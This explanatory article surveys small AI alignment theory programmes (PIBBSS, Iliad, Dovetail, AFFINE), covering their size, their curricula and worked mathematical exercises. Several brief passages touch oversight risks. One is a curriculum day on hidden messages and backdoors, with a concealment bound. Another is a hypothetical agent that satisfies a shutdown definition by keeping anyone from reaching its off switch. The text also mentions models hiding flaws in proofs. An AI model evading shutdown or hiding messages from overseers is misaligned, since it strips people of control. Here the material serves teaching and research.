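In the winter of 2024–25, Alex Altair ran a small agent foundations fellowship, paying four people to work on problems from Altair's own research agenda. The group became Dovetail, which now has funding from the Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British public funder (Dovetail, 2026). AFFINE, first held in April and May 2026, is a month-long retreat in a Czech chateau. In *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*, the organisers promised learning and debate, with no attempt to produce new research.

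| Programme | Dates and length | Location | Places | Prerequisites | Subjects | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS fellowship | Since 2022; about 3 months | London in 2024 and 2026; Cape Town for winter 2026–27 | 20 in 2022, 12 in 2024, about 20 planned for Cape Town | Usually a doctorate or similar research experience | Alignment projects drawing on the fellow's own field | Running, to February 2027 |
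| Refine | August to October 2022 | Hosted by Conjecture | One cohort | Interest in starting a new line of conceptual research | New approaches to alignment | Closed |
| PIBBSS × Iliad residency | Applications closed November 2025; 6 weeks | London or remote | One pilot | Research in mathematics, physics or a related field | Writing a research proposal | Replaced by Iliad's programmes |
| Iliad Intensive | Since April 2026; 4 weeks, or 3 in August | London; Berkeley in August | 16 in April, up to 30 possible later | A strong background in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science | Broad course in technical alignment | Six runs scheduled for 2026 |
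| Iliad Fellowship | Since summer 2026; about 3 months | London or the San Francisco Bay Area | Varies | Mathematical research experience, or the Intensive | Applied mathematics for alignment | Running, to March 2027 |
| Dovetail fellowship | Since winter 2024–25; 3 months at first, then 10 weeks | Remote; UK residents only in 2026 | 4 at first, then a group of about 4 to 6 | Readiness for graduate-level mathematics | Agent foundations, especially world models | 2026 round due to end by mid-August |
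| AFFINE seminar | 28 April to 28 May 2026 | Hostačov, Czechia, with an online version | 30 in person | None fixed | Conceptual problems in aligning superintelligence | Second seminar planned for January 2027 |

Mathematical and conceptual programmes were very small for years. PIBBSS (2026) reports a little over 73 alumni since 2022, while ARENA taught 111 people in its four runs between April 2025 and June 2026, and BlueDot has trained more than 10,000. Iliad has since grown closer to ARENA's size. If all six of its 2026 courses were as large as the first, they had 96 places in total, compared with about 86 in ARENA's three runs that year.

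Iliad was also much easier to get into than ARENA. It accepted 16 of 40 applicants (40%) in April, while ARENA's eighth run accepted about 5%. An organiser told someone who asked that undergraduate calculus and probability, with self-taught linear algebra and real analysis, would probably have been enough in April. So the course was short of applicants as well as places, though Iliad expected later rounds to be more competitive.

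### A month of mathematics

Iliad split the residency with PIBBSS into a taught course, the Iliad Intensive, and a research fellowship. Participants in the Intensive work from ten until six, five days a week, with about six and a half hours of learning a day. Iliad describes the course as similar to ARENA but with more maths and less coding. The organisers mix lectures, reading, discussion, proofs and programming, and found that students liked the exercises and the variety.

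Iliad (2026) has published the materials, including solutions to the mathematical exercises. The April course had 20 modules, one a day, in five groups:

- **Alignment:** what we should want AI systems to do, how companies currently train them to do it, and when learning from human feedback would give the right goal.
- **Learning:** why neural networks work as well as they do, and which training examples cause which behaviour.
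- **Interpretability:** a day of PyTorch, a day on the methods that ARENA teaches, and two days on mathematical theories of what a network should represent.
- **Agency:** reinforcement learning, ideal agents such as AIXI, agent foundations and world models.
- **Safety guarantees:** debate between AI systems, hidden messages and backdoors, and attempts to prove that an explanation of a network is accurate.

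The curriculum covers far more topics than a bootcamp, but in less depth. Students study Löb's theorem, logical induction and several decision theories in a single day. On the day about hidden messages, they prove that perfect concealment requires the sender and receiver to share at least as much secret randomness as the message contains. For example, hiding one of four equally likely messages requires two shared secret bits.

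### Working out the value of a machine

On the reinforcement learning day, students could program small grid worlds following ARENA's exercises or work through a sheet of proofs. One result on the sheet is an exact solution to the Bellman equation, which gives the expected reward from each situation.

Imagine a machine that is either working or broken. A working machine earns 10 points an hour and has an even chance of being broken an hour later. A broken machine earns nothing, but a mechanic always has it working again an hour later. We count each hour's points at half the value of the hour before. Call the value of starting with a working machine W, and with a broken one B. Then

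W = 10 + 0.5 × (0.5W + 0.5B)

B = 0 + 0.5 × W

In each line, the value is the points earned now plus half the expected value an hour later. Putting B = 0.5W into the first line gives W = 10 + 0.375W, so W = 16 and B = 8.

With a hundred situations we would have a hundred equations, so it helps to write them all at once. Let v be the list of values, r the list of points earned now, and γ the discount, here 0.5. Let P be a table whose rows give the chances of moving from each situation to every other. The equations become

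v = r + γPv, so (I − γP)v = r, and v = (I − γP)⁻¹r

where I is the table that leaves any list unchanged. The last step needs a proof, because some tables have no inverse. If I − γP had none, there would be a list v, not all zeros, with v = γPv. Take the entry of v furthest from zero and call its size M. Each entry of Pv is a weighted average of the entries of v, so its size is at most M, and each entry of γPv has a size of at most γM. Since γ is below 1, γM is smaller than M. But v is equal to γPv and has an entry of size M, which is a contradiction. The inverse therefore exists, and there is exactly one right list of values.

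A student who chose the programming exercises could reach the same numbers by starting both values at 0 and applying the two equations repeatedly. The first four rounds give 10, 12.5, 14.4 and 15.2 for W, and 0, 5, 6.3 and 7.2 for B. The averaging argument shows that the largest error at least halves each round, so the values must approach 16 and 8. These values are a fixed point, like those in Garrabrant's exercises, but this proof also gives a way to find it.

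The formula assumes a fixed way of running the machine. Suppose the operator can also run it gently, which earns 9 points an hour and never breaks it. One gentle hour followed by the old routine is worth 9 + 0.5 × 16 = 17, more than the old routine's 16, so the operator should switch. Running the machine gently all the time gives W = 9 + 0.5W, so W = 18 and B = 9. Going back to the old routine for an hour would be worth 10 + 0.5 × (9 + 4.5) = 16.75, which is less than 18, so the search stops. Students prove that this method, policy iteration, always reaches the best policy in a problem with finitely many situations and actions, because the number of policies is finite and every switch is an improvement.

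Someone who has done the proof knows that it depends on γ being less than 1. If γ were 1, later points would count in full and W would grow without limit. A programmer who hasn't done the proof might see the numbers keep rising and look for a bug.

### Finding the gap in an argument

Students can check a proof against a solution sheet, but they have no similar way to check whether a theorem applies to real AI systems. One Iliad module, for example, argues that an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can lose money for ever by paying a little for each swap. It concludes that any agent that reliably avoids such losses must act as if it were maximising a utility function, a consistent measure of value. One commenter objected to this passage as soon as Iliad published it, and another agreed.

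The cycle shows only that circular preferences can lose an agent money. An agent might instead have no preference between some options. Suppose it prefers $11 to $10 but can't rank either against a holiday. It could swap $11 for the holiday, then the holiday for $10, and end up a dollar worse off. It can avoid this by remembering what it gave up and refusing any swap that leaves it with something worse. Such an agent never makes a sure loss, yet no single utility function describes its preferences, since the holiday would have to be worth exactly as much as both $10 and $11.

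Iliad covers some of this on another day, when students see what happens if they drop one of the usual assumptions about preferences. Still, about 20 contributors had worked on the materials, and the overstatement stayed in. Reviewers of conceptual work depend on somebody noticing overstatements like this.

Iliad reports that participants mostly liked the April course and would recommend it. It also admits that the teaching was uneven and that some participants weren't convinced by the choice of topics. This is fair evidence of a promising first attempt, but it doesn't show how many participants can now do research.

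### A month without output

The AFFINE organisers tried not to judge work at all. *AFFINE a retrospective* explains that alignment has no settled way of stating its main problems. Like Wentworth, the organisers think the field rewards quick results, and that the fastest way to get them is to accept somebody else's version of the problem. They wanted thirty people to spend a month looking for better ways to state the problems.

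The syllabus was a list of topics that might matter for aligning a superintelligence. Participants read about a topic, discussed it, and then taught it to somebody else, usually one to one. They could use an app to show which subjects they were willing to explain.

The organisers describe a composite day. After breakfast, one group discusses how brains organise themselves while another designs an experiment to settle a bet about what Claude Code charges for. There is a talk on problems with expected utility theory, then a remote one by Abram Demski on the varieties of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim for it. A participant books a lesson on another topic through the app, plays volleyball, asks a mentor about research methods, and joins an argument at a whiteboard. According to AFFINE's later funding request, four days a week had planned talks and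 workshops, and two had sessions organised by participants.

Participants didn't believe that nobody was judging their output. They kept trying to work out what the organisers secretly wanted and to produce it, another example of Goodhart's law. One participant recalls that the organisers called a compulsory meeting halfway through and told everyone to stop. The organisers say the problem was finally solved when they stated outright that they wanted ambitious theory, with nothing empirical and nothing that anyone could get far with in a month.

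A month later, participants gave AFFINE 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, and rated its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6. On average they were still in touch with 7.3 people from the seminar. Those who worked in governance or communication said it had been more useful to them than governance events. The organisers think they succeeded in getting people to think freely but accept that they can't measure this. Their best evidence is how often people filled and refilled the whiteboards, which shows that participants were thinking together but not how good their thinking was.

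The organisers plan to introduce the hard problems at the start of the next seminar, schedule less, and give each participant a regular mentor. They also want workshops on "builder-breaker", an exercise in which one person proposes a solution and another looks for a way it could fail. The exercise gives feedback, as a failing program does, but a person has to find the failure.

### Why theory is harder to scale

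A teaching assistant at ARENA can help several pairs debug the same exercise, but a theory mentor has to understand each fellow's problem, which often nobody has solved before. Altair supervised four people on four different projects and, according to *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, couldn't keep up with the technical details of all of them, despite having set the projects. Altair later thought some fellows would have been just as happy working together.

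Getting started is slow too. Dovetail's first fellows needed about three months, the full planned length of the fellowship, to learn enough agent foundations to begin research, so Altair extended the fellowship by four months. The fellows wrote four explainers of existing work and two posts with small original results, but no papers. In its 2026 notice, Dovetail expects getting started to take about six weeks of a ten-week fellowship, and asks only for a write-up of some kind.

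Altair contrasts this with empirical projects, where someone can train a small model, test a hypothesis and have a coherent paper in three months even if the hypothesis was wrong. Altair takes some of the blame, since other theorists have produced results that fast, and reports having worked for three years without producing any. Such a record gives a funder or employer little evidence to judge by. PIBBSS had a similar problem in 2022. Its organisers thought 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress, but that too little of it ended up in a form others could read.

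Money and jobs are scarce as well. Dovetail's first fellows earned $25 an hour. AFFINE hoped to keep about ten participants on for a year, but after the seminar its organisers were still trying to start a longer fellowship and were asking donors to pay them the minimum wage for two months. There are some posts for trained theorists, such as a postdoctoral position in the mathematics of interpretability that PrincInt advertised at 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year. *Why I funded PIBBSS* explains a $25,000 donation to that programme. The donor thought MATS had the better mix of research, but saw PIBBSS as a source of basic research that might rarely pay off yet could be critical if alignment turns out to be very hard.

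Organisers have mostly responded by using less of their mentors' time. AFFINE has participants teach each other. PIBBSS considered more peer support and now prefers experienced researchers, who need less guidance. Dovetail judges applicants partly on a research proposal, which selects for people who can find a problem on their own. The proposal takes 6 to 10 hours, and Dovetail pays applicants £200 for it.

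Iliad has responded by writing the course down. Twenty contributors is a lot for a class of 16, but other teachers can reuse the materials. Dovetail has already put them on its reading list, and Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course in Toronto, lists them as suggested reading. Students there would get a grade for a final project, from a university that already employs mathematicians. This seems the most promising way to reach more people, at least for the parts of the subject with settled definitions. Agent foundations may not suit this approach. In *About this wiki*, Altair explains that Dovetail presents its agenda as linked pages because the ideas don't fall into a clear order.

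### Where the mathematics meets the experiments

The two kinds of training overlap most in singular learning theory. Different settings of a network's weights can produce the same behaviour, and the theory measures how much the weights can vary near a good solution without making the network perform much worse.

If a network has one weight, w, and its loss is w², the loss stays below 0.0001 as long as w is between −0.01 and 0.01. If the loss is w⁴ instead, w can be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, a range ten times as wide. As the limit on the loss is lowered, the first range shrinks in proportion to the square root of the limit and the second in proportion to the fourth root. The exponents, 1/2 and 1/4, are the local learning coefficients. A lower coefficient means that more of the nearby weights do almost equally well, and in this sense the solution is simpler.

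The coefficient matters because of a formula by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. For a Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible setting of the weights by how well it fits the data, the cost of a solution is roughly

F = nL + λ log n

where n is the number of examples, L the average loss, λ the local learning coefficient and log the natural logarithm. The learner favours the solution with the lowest F. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.02 and λ = 5, and a complicated one has L = 0.01 and λ = 10. With 100 examples, the simple one costs 2 + 23 = 25 and the complicated one 1 + 46 = 47. With 10,000 examples, they cost 200 + 46 = 246 and 100 + 92 = 192. Somewhere in between, the learner abandons the simple solution for the more accurate one.

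Researchers who study how networks develop look for similar switches during training, such as the sudden appearance of induction heads. According to Iliad's module on training dynamics, this work could help people detect new abilities early. The formula describes Bayesian learning, but developers train networks by gradient descent, so only experiments can show how far the comparison holds. Students need PyTorch to run these experiments, as well as the theory to know what to measure.

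Computational mechanics makes a different prediction, that an ideal predictor of text generated by a hidden process must track how likely each hidden state is. Iliad's students design such processes and examine evidence that transformers trained on them store these probabilities in the residual stream, in the geometric pattern the theory predicts. As in ARENA's induction exercise, the experimenter knows what to look for before examining the model's internals, but here the prediction comes from a theorem.

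PIBBSS has moved in the same direction. In 2022 its organisers found that fellows needed to know more machine learning to apply their ideas to current systems. PIBBSS reported that by 2024 more projects involved such systems. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematics professor at Toronto, worked out further terms in Watanabe's formula. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, found that the features in sparse autoencoders don't occur independently, which matters because superposition works best when features rarely appear together. Six of eight mentors rated their fellow's results at 7 out of 10 or higher. The organisers said they wanted a better balance of research directions the following year, so they may have felt the fellowship had gone a little too far towards experiments.

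### When AI can prove the theorem

AI systems now prove research-level theorems, which changes what a theorist needs to learn. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes alarm among a mathematician's colleagues at daily news of amateurs getting career-defining proofs by asking GPT. Senior researchers are leaving for AI companies. A year earlier, these colleagues reacted to warnings about AI with disbelief, and now they also ask what they should do.

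AFFINE's organisers have thought most about the consequences for training. They expect AI to keep improving fastest at well-specified problems whose answers are easy to check, and more slowly at deciding what the problem is. Demski told them that Claude 4.8 had passed "some sort of tipping point" for him because he could keep making progress with it. The organisers found a later model, Fable, much better still at technical mathematics. They conclude that the decisive skill will be finding the right questions and stating them clearly.

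Suppose a theorist defines a safe agent as one that always stops when somebody presses its off switch. An AI system proves that a certain design meets the definition, and a proof checker confirms the proof. The design might meet the definition by making sure that nobody ever reaches the switch. The proof is correct, but the definition left out what the theorist cared about, and no proof checker can detect that.

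*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* recommends that theorists prepare by agreeing on formal definitions and compiling banks of questions for AI systems to answer. Proof checkers would then protect them from a model that hides flaws in its argument. At the time of the first Dovetail fellowship, Altair wanted formal proofs of two theorems about control and regulation, but dropped the idea because contractors would have cost too much. AI systems are now well suited to writing such proofs, but getting a group of theorists to agree on what "agent" or "world model" should mean takes longer.

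The programmes have changed less than this might suggest. AFFINE was designed from the start to put questions before proofs. Dovetail's fellows turn loose ideas into definitions and then prove theorems about them, as researchers in agent foundations usually have. Iliad's April syllabus was still full of proofs, and Iliad (2026) selected people for its later programmes by their estimated mathematical strength. Testing for mathematical strength is still sensible, because someone who has never proved anything will struggle to see what a definition leaves out. But a language model can now do the Bellman exercise in seconds, so it is a weaker test than it was, and the same is true of the Bob-and-Alice replication. A better exercise might be to give students a proved theorem about a safe agent and ask them to design an unsafe agent that satisfies it.

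Iliad added three more fellowship rounds, starting in October, November and December 2026, because it thinks powerful AI is close and wants people in the field sooner. The December round ends in March 2027. One of the people behind the announcement of these rounds, who posts as self embedded agent, thought superintelligence might arrive by Christmas if companies kept racing.
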